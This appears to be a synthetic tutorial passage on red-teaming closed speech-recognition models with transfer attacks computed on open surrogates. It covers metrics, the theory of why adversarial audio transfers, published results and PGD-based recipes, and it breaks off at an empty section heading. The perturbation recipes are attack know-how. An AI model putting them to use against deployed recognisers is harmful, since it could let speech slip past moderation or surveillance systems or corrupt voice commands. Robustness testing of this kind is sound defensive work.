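# Testing the robustness of closed speech models before release with surrogate models and transfer attacks

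## Speech models, adversarial audio and the tester's access

Automatic speech recognition converts spoken language into text, now mostly with neural networks. Captions, dictation, call-centre transcripts, in-car controls and voice assistants depend on it. Before releasing such a network, a developer normally measures its accuracy on clean and noisy recordings. Adversarial audio is a different hazard, in which an attacker computes a small change to a recording, called a perturbation, that makes the network's transcript wrong but leaves the speech clear to a human listener.

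A perturbation is easiest to compute with white-box access to the network's weights (the numbers set in training) and gradients. The gradients show how the network's error would change with each small change in the input. Black-box access covers only the outputs, and outsiders rarely get more than that from a commercial speech model. They can still compute the perturbation on an open model, called the surrogate, and apply it unchanged to the closed model, called the target. This is a transfer attack, and the tester uses it to estimate the target's robustness.

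### How the models turn sound into words

Many open recognisers use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method that doesn't require anyone to mark which stretch of audio belongs to which letter. The network divides the audio into short frames and, in each frame, assigns a probability to every letter, the space and a special "blank". A simple decoder takes the most likely symbol in each frame, merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. The frames h, e, e, l, blank, l, o become "hello"; without the blank, the two l's would merge into one. Many frame sequences can reduce to the same phrase, so, as *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains, the phrase's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those sequences, each calculated by multiplying its frame probabilities. Training lowers the negative logarithm of that sum for the correct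 transcript, and an attacker who wants errors can raise the same quantity.

Two well-known open models work this way. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, described a network that turns the raw waveform into one output about every 20 milliseconds. They first trained it on unlabelled speech, hiding about half of the time steps and having the network pick out the true content of each from among distractors. They then added an output layer for characters and trained the network further with CTC on transcribed speech. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, kept that architecture but changed the first stage of training so that the network predicts which cluster of similar sounds each hidden frame belongs to. They also finished with CTC training on letters.

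Whisper, a family of open models from OpenAI, has a different design. According to the paper that introduced it, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), Whisper first converts the waveform into an 80-channel log-Mel spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each frequency band, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An encoder turns the chart into vectors, and a decoder writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025), the probability of the next token depends on the encoded speech, a few prompt tokens and all the tokens already written.

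That last dependence changes how the model fails. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of both designs under attack. CTC models made local errors, misspelling words or breaking them into fragments. Whisper's decoder could fall into repetition, or produce fluent text unrelated to the audio, with nothing to alert a reader who had not heard the recording. For example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitling credit and a thank-you for watching.

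Speech-language models answer a spoken request instead of transcribing it. A typical design feeds the output of a speech encoder to a large language model, which processes it much like a text prompt and generates a reply. Errors are harder to score in replies than in transcripts because many different replies would be acceptable. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren et al., 2020) also covers speaker verification, which checks whether a voice sample matches the speaker's claimed identity and produces no transcript.

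### Counting errors and measuring loudness

For recognisers the usual measure of damage is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the transcript with the words actually spoken, finds the smallest number of edits that separates them and divides by the number of spoken words:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words spoken. If a speaker says the ten words "please turn off the kitchen lights before you go out" and the transcript reads "please turn on the kitchen light before go out now", two words are wrong, one is missing and one is extra, so the WER is 4/10, or 40%. WER can exceed 100% because the number of insertions has no upper limit. A perfect transcript of the same sentence followed by twelve invented words would score 120%. Nafez and colleagues measured 164.2% when they attacked the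 public Whisper-medium model with its own gradients on Arabic speech.

WER treats all words alike. In a ten-word instruction, writing "on" for "off" reverses the meaning but counts as one error, the same as a misspelt name. The Portuguese train sentence also has ten words. The seven-word text that replaced it counts as seven substitutions and three deletions, which gives a WER of 100%, the same as seven words of gibberish would.

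The loudness of the perturbation needs a measure too, since anyone can ruin a transcript by drowning the speech. Most of the recent work uses the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(energy of the speech / energy of the perturbation)

A higher signal-to-noise ratio means a quieter perturbation relative to the speech. At 20 dB, the perturbation has a hundredth of the speech's energy. Its root-mean-square amplitude, roughly the typical height of the wave, is 10% of the speech's, because amplitude is proportional to the square root of energy. At 27 dB, the energy is about one five-hundredth of the speech's and the amplitude about 4.5%.

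*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how much the signal has changed, not what a person hears. For their 27 dB audio, Nafez and colleagues computed a standard intelligibility score of 0.97 out of 1 and described a steady background hiss, faintly audible in the pauses. Software produced that score, and a panel of listeners would be better evidence.

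Decibel figures from different papers are not always comparable. Carlini and Wagner reported an average of −31 dB, but they compared the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the recording, so this does not correspond to an SNR of 31 dB. When a perturbation covers only part of a recording, the SNR also depends on whether the tester calculates it over that part or the whole recording.

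### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Random noise does far less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same loudness, because it isn't aimed at the features that the network's output depends on. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Hearing the Unspoken*, using wav2vec 2.0 and LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook readings. They altered three seconds of each recording at 20 dB. White noise left the WER within 0.2% of the clean figure. In their strongest setting, a perturbation from a generator they had trained against the same model raised the WER from 2.05% to 35.63%.

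Good results on ordinary noise can therefore be misleading. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of varied internet audio, and the survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) attributes its robustness to background noise, accents and speaking styles to that variety. Nafez and colleagues tested a Whisper-medium model that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on Polish. Mixing the babble of other voices into the audio at 15 dB raised the WER only from 9.6% to 12.9%. They then computed perturbations on the public Whisper-medium and added them to the Polish model's input at 27 dB, with about a sixteenth of the babble's power, and the WER rose to 86.7%.

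Attacks can also be untargeted, seeking any error, or targeted, seeking a particular output. In an example from Abdullah and colleagues, a speaker says "lock". An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is anything but LOCK, while a targeted one might need it to be OPEN. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, write the two conditions as f(x + δ) ≠ y and f(x + δ) = t, where f is the model, x the recording, δ the perturbation, y the correct transcript and t the attacker's chosen text.

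Taken literally, the untargeted condition counts one misspelling as a success. Carlini and Wagner thought such attacks on speech mostly uninteresting because getting "sentense" in place of "sentence" does little for an attacker. Nafez and colleagues do find untargeted attacks interesting, but they require a large rise in WER, which they say would be useful to, for example, people trying to get speech past moderation, keyword search or compliance monitoring. Both positions are reasonable once the criterion is clear. An attack success rate, the share of test recordings on which an attack works, means little until the tester has defined "works" as any error, a WER above some threshold or an exact match with the chosen text.

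Results from untargeted and targeted attacks do not substitute for each other. Nafez and colleagues note that a model that kept the correct transcript under every small perturbation would also resist targeted attacks, though they do not claim that any model achieves this. But a high WER under untargeted attack shows only that an outsider can make the transcript unreliable, not that the outsider can choose the words.

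### Who runs the test

The tester's access may differ from the expected attacker's, and this difference is much of the reason to use surrogates. A developer who holds the target's weights can compute perturbations using the target's own gradients and measure the damage they do. This measurement, the white-box ceiling, is a worst case that assumes the attacker has obtained the weights. Most of the attackers a developer expects will have only a public model and perhaps a customer account. To find out what they could do, the developer has to run the attack from a surrogate, without using the target's weights.

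The two tests can lead to different recommendations. Nafez and colleagues hardened a Polish Whisper-medium in two ways. Standard adversarial fine-tuning trains the model on perturbations computed against itself, while their own method relies heavily on perturbations computed on the public Whisper.

| Attack on the hardened Polish model | Standard adversarial fine-tuning | Nafez and colleagues' method |
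|---|---|---|
| Perturbations from the target's own gradients | 57.0% WER | 57.5% WER |
| Perturbations from the public Whisper-medium | 44.0% WER | 24.2% WER |

The direct attack alone would give a developer no reason to prefer either version, but the attack from the public model separates them by about 20 points. That gap somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the method trained on perturbations from the same public model used in the test. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

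A company that builds on another firm's closed model can submit recordings and read the output, but it has no access to gradients and so cannot compute the white-box ceiling. It might, for example, sell a transcription product for clinics and send its customers' audio to a recogniser it does not own. Abdullah and colleagues distinguish systems that return only a transcript from systems that also return probabilities, such as 90% for LOCK and 7% for LOOK. Probabilities make it easier to refine an attack by trial and error, because they can change even when the transcript does not. The company can use a surrogate's gradients in place of those the provider withholds.

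Before release, a developer may give an outside evaluator supervised access to the weights, an interface with a limit on requests, or, for a time, no access. The evaluator can save time by making test audio on open models before the target is ready, then running it as soon as access is granted.

Published labels for access do not exactly match these situations. Chen and colleagues use white-box, grey-box and black-box for full, partial and no knowledge of a system's parts. Abdullah and colleagues use black-box for an attacker who knows only what task the system performs, and "no-box" for one who doesn't know even that. Neither set of labels specifies how often the tester may query the target, which matters at least as much as what the tester knows about it.

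### Contact with the target

A tester who has no contact with the target attacks one or more open models as surrogates and infers what would happen to the target. The result is a forecast, because the tester has measured nothing on the target, and it assumes that the target shares the surrogates' weaknesses. An evaluator who must give an opinion before the developer grants access can offer only this kind of forecast.

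In a scoring run, the tester measures the attack's effect on the target instead of predicting it. The tester finishes the adversarial audio on the surrogate, runs it through the target once and doesn't adjust it afterwards. The clean version of each recording should also go through the target, because the damage is the difference between the two word error rates. A thousand recordings therefore need two thousand submissions, or three thousand if the tester adds a random-noise version of each as a control.

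Many papers call this arrangement "zero-query", meaning that the target receives no queries while the audio is being made, only the finished files afterwards. Fang and colleagues use the term in this sense, as do Nafez and colleagues. Xie and colleagues call the same procedure "strict black-box transfer". They train their generator against one model, freeze it and test it on a different model.

A scoring run imitates an attacker who gets no feedback. Abdullah and colleagues describe such an attacker, whose phone calls pass through a surveillance system that turns them into searchable text. She can put any audio she likes into the system but never sees a transcript, so she cannot learn from failed attempts and must prepare her audio on another model.

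In a direct black-box audit, by contrast, the tester submits a recording, reads the target's output, changes the perturbation and submits again. Among the earlier methods for which Fang and colleagues list a definite query count, this takes from about 1,500 to about 300,000 queries. A tester can easily turn a transfer test into a direct audit without noticing. For example, they might look at the results of a scoring run, drop the surrogate that did worst, make new audio and submit that. The target's answers have then shaped the attack, so the new figure describes an attacker who could also have seen those answers.

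## Why audio altered to fool one model can fool another

A transfer attack works only if the surrogate and the target respond to some of the same small changes in the sound. Separately trained models often do, and a short calculation with their gradients gives a first estimate of how much of an attack's effect transfers.

### The angle between two gradients

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, one for each sample of the sound wave. Call the list x, and write L(x) for the target's loss, the quantity that training lowers, which for a CTC model is the negative logarithm of the correct transcript's probability. The target's gradient g lists how steeply the loss rises as each number in x increases. For a small perturbation δ, multiplying each change by its slope and adding up the results gives approximately the rise in loss:

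L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ δ · g

Suppose the perturbation may have length ε. Its length is the square root of its energy, so a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio fixes ε for a given recording. With the target's own gradient, the best choice is a step of length ε straight along g, which raises the loss by ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. A tester who has only the surrogate steps along the surrogate's gradient instead, and the target's loss rises by about

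ε ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is therefore the share of the white-box damage that survives the transfer.

Suppose a recording has only three samples, the target's gradient is (3, 4, 0), the surrogate's is (3, 0, 4), and the step has length ε = 0.1. Both gradients have length 5, so the step along the surrogate's gradient is (0.06, 0, 0.08), which raises the target's loss by 3 × 0.06 = 0.18. A step along the target's own gradient is (0.06, 0.08, 0) and raises the loss by 0.50. The ratio of the two rises is 0.36, the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Both models are sensitive to the first sample, but most of the surrogate's step changes the third, which has no effect on the target's loss.

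A cosine of 0.36 is far higher than random noise would typically give. Three seconds of speech at 16,000 samples a second is a list of 48,000 numbers. A random change to those numbers typically has a cosine of about 1/√48,000, or 0.005, with any given gradient, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. A change of the same size along a surrogate's gradient would affect the target's loss about ten times as much, even if the cosine between the two models' gradients were only 0.05.

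Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this formula and used it to identify what transfer depends on. The length of the target's gradient limits the damage that a perturbation of a given size can do, whichever surrogate it comes from. The cosine determines how much of that damage a particular surrogate can cause. They also considered a factor outside the formula, which is how much the surrogate's loss varies when it is retrained on a fresh sample of similar data. If the loss varies a lot, an attack will probably exploit a quirk of one trained copy that the target does not have.

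Their experiments used small classifiers, none of them for speech. For one task, telling handwritten 8s from 9s, they trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images and never queried the targets. Across pairs of models, the cosine correlated with the ratio of transfer damage to white-box damage. Attacks transferred better on average from surrogates trained with strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the learned function smooth. Cutting those surrogates' training data to a fifth made little difference. Experiments on Android malware gave similar results.

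The formula also shows why a weak transfer result is ambiguous. In the example, the target's loss rose by only 0.18 because its gradient, of length 5, was poorly aligned with the surrogate's. A target with a gradient of length 1.8 and a perfectly aligned surrogate would give the same increase. A tester without the weights couldn't distinguish the two targets from this result, but an attacker with the weights could raise the first target's loss by 0.50 and the second's by no more than 0.18.

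Nafez and colleagues apply the same approximation to speech recognisers to explain why their two hardened Polish models differed greatly under transfer attacks but little under direct ones. Standard adversarial fine-tuning is meant to reduce the overall size of the target's gradient, while training on perturbations from the public model reduces the target's response in the one direction an attacker with that model would choose.

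### Why separate models share weaknesses

Two unrelated directions in a space of 48,000 dimensions would be almost at right angles, so the formula does not explain why the gradients of separately trained models should agree. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the overlap on images of handwritten digits. They searched for many perturbations of the same image, all at right angles to one another, that each fooled the surrogate, then counted how many also fooled the target.

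The number of such perturbations depends on how easily the model errs. Suppose a step along the gradient raises the loss five times as much as an error requires. Then a step of the same length in any direction with a cosine of at least 1/5 to the gradient is also enough to cause an error. At most 25 of these directions can be perpendicular to one another, because their squared cosines cannot add up to more than 1. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a full set of 25 can always be found if the input has enough dimensions.

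For two simple, fully connected networks, an average of 44 directions fooled the surrogate, and 25 of those also fooled the target. Random combinations of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, a design better suited to images, 15 directions fooled the surrogate and only about 2 of those also fooled the target. Random combinations still fooled that target 63% of the time.

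They also measured how far an image had to move in a given direction before each model changed its answer. For most pairs of models, the two switching points were closer to each other than to the original image, so a perturbation somewhat larger than the one needed to fool the surrogate will usually fool the target too. This held even when the target had adversarial training. The surrogate switched at an average distance of 1.64, the target's switching point differed from that by 0.63 on average, and the perturbation had a length of 5.

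Adversarial inputs don't always transfer between models, however. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial images transferred between them. They then added a pattern to two central pixels that identified the digit perfectly but that only the quadratic model could use. After retraining, both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbation that fooled one did not fool the other. For adversarial inputs to transfer, two accurate, easily fooled models must also rely on some of the same features of the input. A tester therefore can't draw conclusions about a target speech model just from showing that a surrogate is easy to fool.

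### Where the approximation fails

The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is reasonable only for small perturbations or gently curved losses. In the three-sample example, the target's loss initially rises by 1.8 per unit of length along the surrogate's gradient. If the second derivative in that direction is −20, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.08 instead of 0.18, and a step of 0.2 lowers it by 0.04, making the correct transcript slightly more likely. Most strong attacks take many small steps and recompute the surrogate's gradient at each one, so the angle at the clean recording applies only to the first step.

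According to the formula, no surrogate can do more damage than the target's own gradient, because a cosine cannot exceed 1, but in practice some do. Demontis and colleagues saw this when they corrupted a classifier's training data, and they cite an earlier report of the same effect with perturbed inputs. They explain that a smoother surrogate can guide an attack past small bumps in the target's loss where a direct attack would get stuck. Standard gradient attacks can also fall short on speech models. In every test without a processing delay, the generator that Xie and colleagues trained against wav2vec 2.0 did more damage than a standard gradient attack on the same model, although only the gradient attack could use the whole recording. A white-box test therefore measures only the damage the chosen attack can do, which may be less than the maximum.

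To fool a model, an attack that raises the loss must also change the decoded words. If an attack on a CTC model cuts the correct letter's probability in one frame from 0.90 to 0.60, that frame's contribution to the loss rises by about 0.41, but the letter is still the most likely symbol and the transcript stays the same. If the probability drops from 0.51 to 0.49 and one other symbol has all the remaining probability, the contribution rises by only 0.04, but the decoded letter changes. In Whisper, one wrong token can also cause errors in the tokens that follow.

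How far a perturbation moves the target model's internal representation of the audio may be a useful intermediate measure. On Polish speech, Nafez and colleagues found more character errors in recordings whose representations had moved further. They saw this correlation in models they had already hardened, and measuring the shift requires white-box access.

### Why a chosen sentence transfers poorly

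An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, but a targeted attack judged by exact match succeeds only if every token of the chosen text is right. If each token of a 20-token sentence transfers with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the whole sentence transfers with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An untargeted attack that causes an error in each token with a probability of only 0.1, also independently, produces at least one error in about 88% of 20-token sentences.

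Treating tokens as independent is a simplification, because a model that has produced the first half of a common phrase is more likely to produce the second half. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) tested targeted adversarial audio on several recognisers with and without an extra language model, which favours likely word sequences. The language model improved accuracy on clean speech, but it also increased by 8 to 17 percentage points the share of the attacker's words that appeared in the transcripts, apparently because the chosen texts were ordinary English sentences and the language model corrected errors in transcribing them.

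They also varied how much of the output an attack had to control. On an image classifier with ten classes, they tried to control only the top answer, then the top two in order, and so on. Transfer success started above 30% and fell towards the 10% expected by chance, while success on the surrogate stayed above 95%. For speech, they trained five small recognisers that differed only in their random seeds and attacked each one to add the word "But" to the start of the transcript. The attacks transferred to the other models in 18% of cases on average. They compared this with the 0% that the *SoK* survey had reported for whole sentences, but that figure came from older recognisers of a different design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the smaller goal.

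### The parts of a recogniser that limit targeted transfer

The *SoK* survey found almost no targeted transfer between large recognisers, even between copies with the same design, data and settings. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) tried to explain this by changing one part of a recogniser at a time and measuring the effect on transfer. They began with DeepSpeech, a full-size open recogniser, but the transfer rate was 0% whatever they removed, so they switched to a toy model with about 250,000 adjustable weights that recognises the spoken digits one to nine.

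They trained five copies of the toy model with identical settings and attacked each copy, trying to turn every digit into every other. A transfer counted as a success if both the surrogate and the target output the chosen digit. The success rate was 42% for the unmodified recogniser. They then retrained and attacked five copies of each modified version.

| Change to the recogniser | Targeted transfer rate |
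|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of digits instead of audio | 19% |
| Learned layers instead of a fixed sound-analysis step | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of a recurrent one | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of a symbol per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four words per recording instead of one | 4% |

The fixed step computes mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact description of the frequencies in each frame. Abdullah and colleagues argue that this smooths the input and makes the model harder to fool by transfer. Without this step, transfer fell from 65% after 50 rounds of adjustment to 57% after 500, as the perturbation adapted too closely to one copy of the model. Replacing the recurrent layer, which reads the frames in order and carries information from one to the next, roughly doubled the transfer rate.

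The result for images is easy to misread because the researchers flattened each picture into a one-dimensional list and put it through a speech recogniser, which is a poor way to process pictures. When they attacked ordinary image classifiers, every adversarial image transferred.

The effect of sentence length fits the arithmetic above. If each of four words survives independently with a probability of 0.42, all four survive about 3% of the time, close to the measured 4%. The match may be partly luck, because the five copies also agreed less often on clean audio in the longer task (86%, down from 92%).

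Abdullah and colleagues extrapolated from a digit recogniser to conclude that existing gradient attacks were unlikely to achieve targeted transfer against real recognisers, which need large vocabularies and long outputs. Their full-size tests, on DeepSpeech and the convolutional model wav2letter, confirmed the 0% targeted transfer rate but could not show which factor caused it. The attacks on the digit recogniser also had no fixed limit on loudness, so the percentages don't correspond to any particular signal-to-noise ratio.

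### The comparison of architectures in 2022

Newer models soon produced exceptions. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, compared recognisers trained on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech or, in one case, on 100 hours of it. Some used LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and others used Transformers, which relate all parts of the input to one another directly. Each kind came in two versions, one pairing the encoder with CTC and the other pairing it with a decoder that writes the transcript token by token. The rest were versions of wav2vec 2.0.

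The architectures ranked differently under different direct attacks. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack made the Transformer and wav2vec 2.0 models output the chosen sentence on every test recording, at signal-to-noise ratios of 32 to 40 dB. Against the LSTM models, it needed louder perturbations and succeeded on only 66% to 91% of recordings. But the Transformers resisted an untargeted attack better than the LSTMs did. Encoder-decoder models were generally harder to attack than encoder-only models, though Olivier and Raj suspected that this was because their greater depth made the gradients less useful to the attack, not because the models were more robust.

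They then transferred the audio between selected pairs, using a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB for the untargeted attack. The last column gives the WER of the target's transcript measured against the attacker's chosen text, so a low figure means the attack succeeded.

| Surrogate | Target | Untargeted: WER against the true text | Targeted: WER against the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder | LSTM encoder-decoder with the same encoder | 121% | 86% |
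| Transformer encoder | LSTM encoder-decoder | 14% | 96% |
| LSTM encoder | Transformer encoder-decoder | 34% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 80% | 48% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | 46% | 91% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 37% | 63% |

The two LSTM models shared an encoder. Untargeted audio made with one ruined the other's transcripts, but targeted audio reproduced very little of the chosen text. About half of the chosen text transferred between the two wav2vec 2.0 base models, which had the same pretrained weights. Some also transferred from the large model to the base model, although these had started from different weights. Olivier and Raj believed that this was the first targeted transfer attack on speech recognition.

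The targeted attack also transferred better from the large model to the base model than from base to large. The angle between the two models' gradients at the clean recording is the same whichever one serves as the surrogate, so the difference must come from the rest of the attack's path, the steepness of each target's loss or the decoding.

### The effect of self-supervised pretraining

Both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are first trained on unlabelled speech, a form of self-supervised pretraining. Olivier and Raj suspected that this stage made targeted transfer possible, and with Abdullah they tested the idea using a stronger attack. They gave each of 85 short LibriSpeech recordings an unrelated English sentence as its target text and computed perturbations against wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large together. They used a third self-supervised model to decide when to stop, then sent the finished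 audio to twelve others at about 30 dB.

A targeted attack's score is one minus the WER against the chosen text, so a score of 50% means that the model transcribed roughly half the chosen words, not that half the sentences matched exactly. Six models pretrained on the same kind of audiobook speech as the surrogates scored between 50% and 81%. Two self-supervised models with other or additional pretraining data scored about 20%. The four models without self-supervised pretraining scored between 6% and 8%, and a louder perturbation, at 22 dB, lowered those scores further. The 30 dB audio still gave these four models WERs of 63% to 91% against the true text, so not having self-supervised pretraining protected them much better from targeted attacks than from untargeted ones.

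Because the twelve models differed in many ways besides pretraining, Olivier and colleagues also trained wav2vec 2.0 networks from scratch on transcribed speech alone and compared them with pretrained versions of the same architecture. This time they scored by character, a scale on which two unrelated English sentences score 15% to 20%. Perturbations from pretrained surrogates with 960 hours of transcribed training speech scored 25% to 47% on separately pretrained targets, but only 7% to 11% on the networks trained from scratch. Perturbations from the two networks trained from scratch scored 2% to 3% on pretrained targets, and 19% and 23% on each other.

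The networks trained from scratch also recognised speech less accurately, with WERs of 9.1% and 11.3% on clean speech, and the team could not reproduce the 3.0% that the wav2vec 2.0 paper reported for such a model. As a control, the team included pretrained models that had seen only one or ten hours of transcribed speech and had clean WERs of 24.5% and 11.1%. Attacks made with separately pretrained large surrogates still scored 37% to 43% against these weak models, so poor accuracy doesn't explain why the targets trained from scratch resisted the attacks.

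Olivier and colleagues concluded that targeted transfer needs self-supervised pretraining in both models, but the evidence is less clear for the surrogate. The surrogates trained from scratch did badly, but so did a pretrained surrogate with ten hours of transcribed speech, which scored only 13% and 6% on the two large pretrained targets. Those trained from scratch may have failed partly because they recognised speech poorly.

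Olivier and colleagues hypothesise that these attacks transfer because the two models' learned features overlap, but they did not measure the overlap. Speech is highly redundant, so a recogniser can transcribe it using many combinations of cues, and two models trained only to transcribe may use different ones. A model that has to predict missing parts of the input must learn much more of what the signal contains, so two such models should share more features. An attack that makes a model output a long chosen sentence depends on many features at once, so it would need this larger overlap to transfer.

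Even with pretrained models, transfer depended on how the attack was computed. The team computed the perturbations with dropout on, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network at each step. Without dropout, the attack converged faster on the surrogate but did not transfer to other models at all. This agrees with Demontis and colleagues' finding for images that an attack fitted too closely to one surrogate is less likely to work on other models.

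### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent results are consistent with the idea that transfer depends on shared features. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) added a term to existing attacks that steers the perturbation towards low-level acoustic features taken from speech representation models. If different recognisers rely on similar low-level features, an attack on those features should transfer better than one fitted to a single model's output. The researchers report that the added term significantly improved transfer across three modern recognisers without reducing audio quality.

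*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested whether attacks built on Whisper-small transfer to other models. Its feature-based attack transferred to smaller and larger Whisper models better than the attacks it was compared with. Most of those other attacks had little effect on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 models with CTC. Whisper differs from these models in its training data, training objective and decoder, so the poor transfer can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

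Self-supervision is also unnecessary for untargeted transfer when the models share weights. Whisper learned from transcribed audio, and Nafez and colleagues' perturbations still transferred from the public model to its fine-tuned versions. The 2022 claim about self-supervision covers only an attacker who wants particular words from a separately trained model. Testing that claim on newer systems would require training the same architecture with and without self-supervised pretraining, to similar accuracy, then measuring both the transfer rate and the angle between the models' gradients.

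## Making the test audio on a surrogate

A surrogate's gradient shows how to change a recording, but the value of the test also depends on which recordings the tester uses, how large a change they allow and what they compare the results with. The tester should decide all three before sending any adversarial audio to the target.

### Recordings, success criterion and budget

The tester starts with recordings that the target transcribes correctly, because an attack can't spoil a transcript that is already wrong. To find them, the tester runs the unaltered recordings through the target once, which gives no information about how it responds to perturbations. Leaving out difficult recordings makes the test set easier than real speech, so the tester should report how many were dropped. Alternatively, the tester can keep every recording and report the clean WER beside the adversarial one. *Transferable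 Adversarial Attacks against ASR* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this with the first 500 recordings from each of two English collections, LibriSpeech and LJ Speech.

The success criterion can change the main reported result considerably. Jin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if more than half of the characters in the target's transcript differed from the original text. One attack on Whisper-large-v3 succeeded on 29.5% of recordings by this rule, while the average WER on the same recordings was 51.4%.

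The budget is the largest perturbation the tester allows. Many attacks cap the change to each individual sample of the sound wave at some value ε. Nafez and colleagues calculate ε from the signal-to-noise ratio they want, which is 27 dB:

ε = √(P(x) / 10^2.7)

P(x) is the mean power of the speech, so ε is about 4.5% of the speech's root-mean-square amplitude. If no sample changes by more than ε, the perturbation's mean power is at most ε², and the SNR is therefore at least 27 dB.

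Gao and colleagues instead used the same two caps for every recording, 0.002 and 0.0035 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. These gave average SNRs of 35 and 30 dB. Under a fixed cap, the perturbation is louder relative to a quiet recording, so halving a recording's amplitude lowers its SNR by 6 dB.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to compute the perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, an untargeted attack climbs the surrogate's loss:

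x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ℓ(xₜ; y)) )

Here x is the clean recording, xₜ is the altered recording after t steps, y is the correct transcript, ℓ is the surrogate's loss and ∇ℓ is its gradient. The sign function reduces each slope in the gradient to its direction, +1 or −1, and α is the step size. If an audio sample moves more than ε from its original value, the projection Π returns it to the nearest value within that limit. For example, with α = 0.001 and ε = 0.002, a sample whose slope stays positive is 0.001 above its original value after one step and 0.002 above it after two. A third step would raise it to 0.003 above, so the projection returns it to 0.002. For a targeted attack, y is the attacker's chosen text, and each step goes in the direction that lowers the loss instead of raising it.

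The update uses signs because the cap applies to each sample separately. For a small perturbation, the loss rises most when every sample moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, and the rise is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. In the earlier example, the target's gradient is (3, 4, 0) and the surrogate's is (3, 0, 4). The surrogate's step is (ε, 0, ε), which raises the target's loss by 3ε, while a step based on the target's own gradient would raise it by 7ε. The surrogate's step therefore produces 43% of the possible rise, compared with 36% when the cap applies to the perturbation's total length.

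The tester will submit a waveform, so the gradient has to reach the waveform itself. Many recognisers first convert sound into a chart of frequencies, and some software for this step does not compute gradients. Gao and colleagues wrote a version that does.

After the last step, the tester saves the audio to a file and runs that file through the surrogate. If the surrogate still transcribes it correctly, the attack has failed, and a correct transcript from the target is not evidence that the target is robust. Saving can change the perturbation slightly. An ordinary 16-bit file rounds each sample to the nearest 1/32,768. This matters little when ε is 0.002, which is about 65 times as large, but a compressed format may remove much more of the perturbation.

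The tester then freezes the files and runs the scoring. Some experiments have not kept making the audio separate from scoring it. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, sent unfinished audio to commercial services every ten iterations in some of their tests, and counted a success if a service returned the chosen command. If each unfinished version had an independent 5% chance of working, 20 such checks would produce at least one success 64% of the time, compared with 5% for a single check of a frozen file with the same chance.

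### Overfitting to the surrogate

An attack overfits when it exploits details of the surrogate that the target does not share. The surrogate's WER may keep rising, or stay at 100%, while the perturbation gets no better at fooling other models. In the digit experiments by Abdullah and colleagues, the transfer rate without a fixed sound-analysis step was lower after 500 rounds than after 50.

Damage to the surrogate is a poor guide to transfer. Gao and colleagues attacked Speech2Text (S2T), a family of open Transformer recognisers, using S2T-medium as the surrogate and S2T-small as the target. On LibriSpeech at 30 dB, PGD gave a WER of 100% on the surrogate and 39.5% on the target. A modified attack that ignores silence at the ends of the recording gave a lower WER on the surrogate (88.9%) but a higher one on the target (65.9%).

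Deng, Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Time Shuffle*, using a wav2vec 2.0 surrogate. A plain iterative attack gave a WER of 143.8% on the surrogate and 12.4% on a Conformer, a recogniser that combines convolutional and Transformer layers. An attack that rescales the audio before computing gradients gave 55.2% on the surrogate and 21.9% on the Conformer. A tester who chose between the two by their WER on the surrogate would have picked the attack that transferred worse.

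Another open model, not used in the optimisation, can help the tester decide when to stop. Olivier and colleagues used a third model this way. The tester can also change the attack so that it depends less on one surrogate.

### Momentum and speech masks

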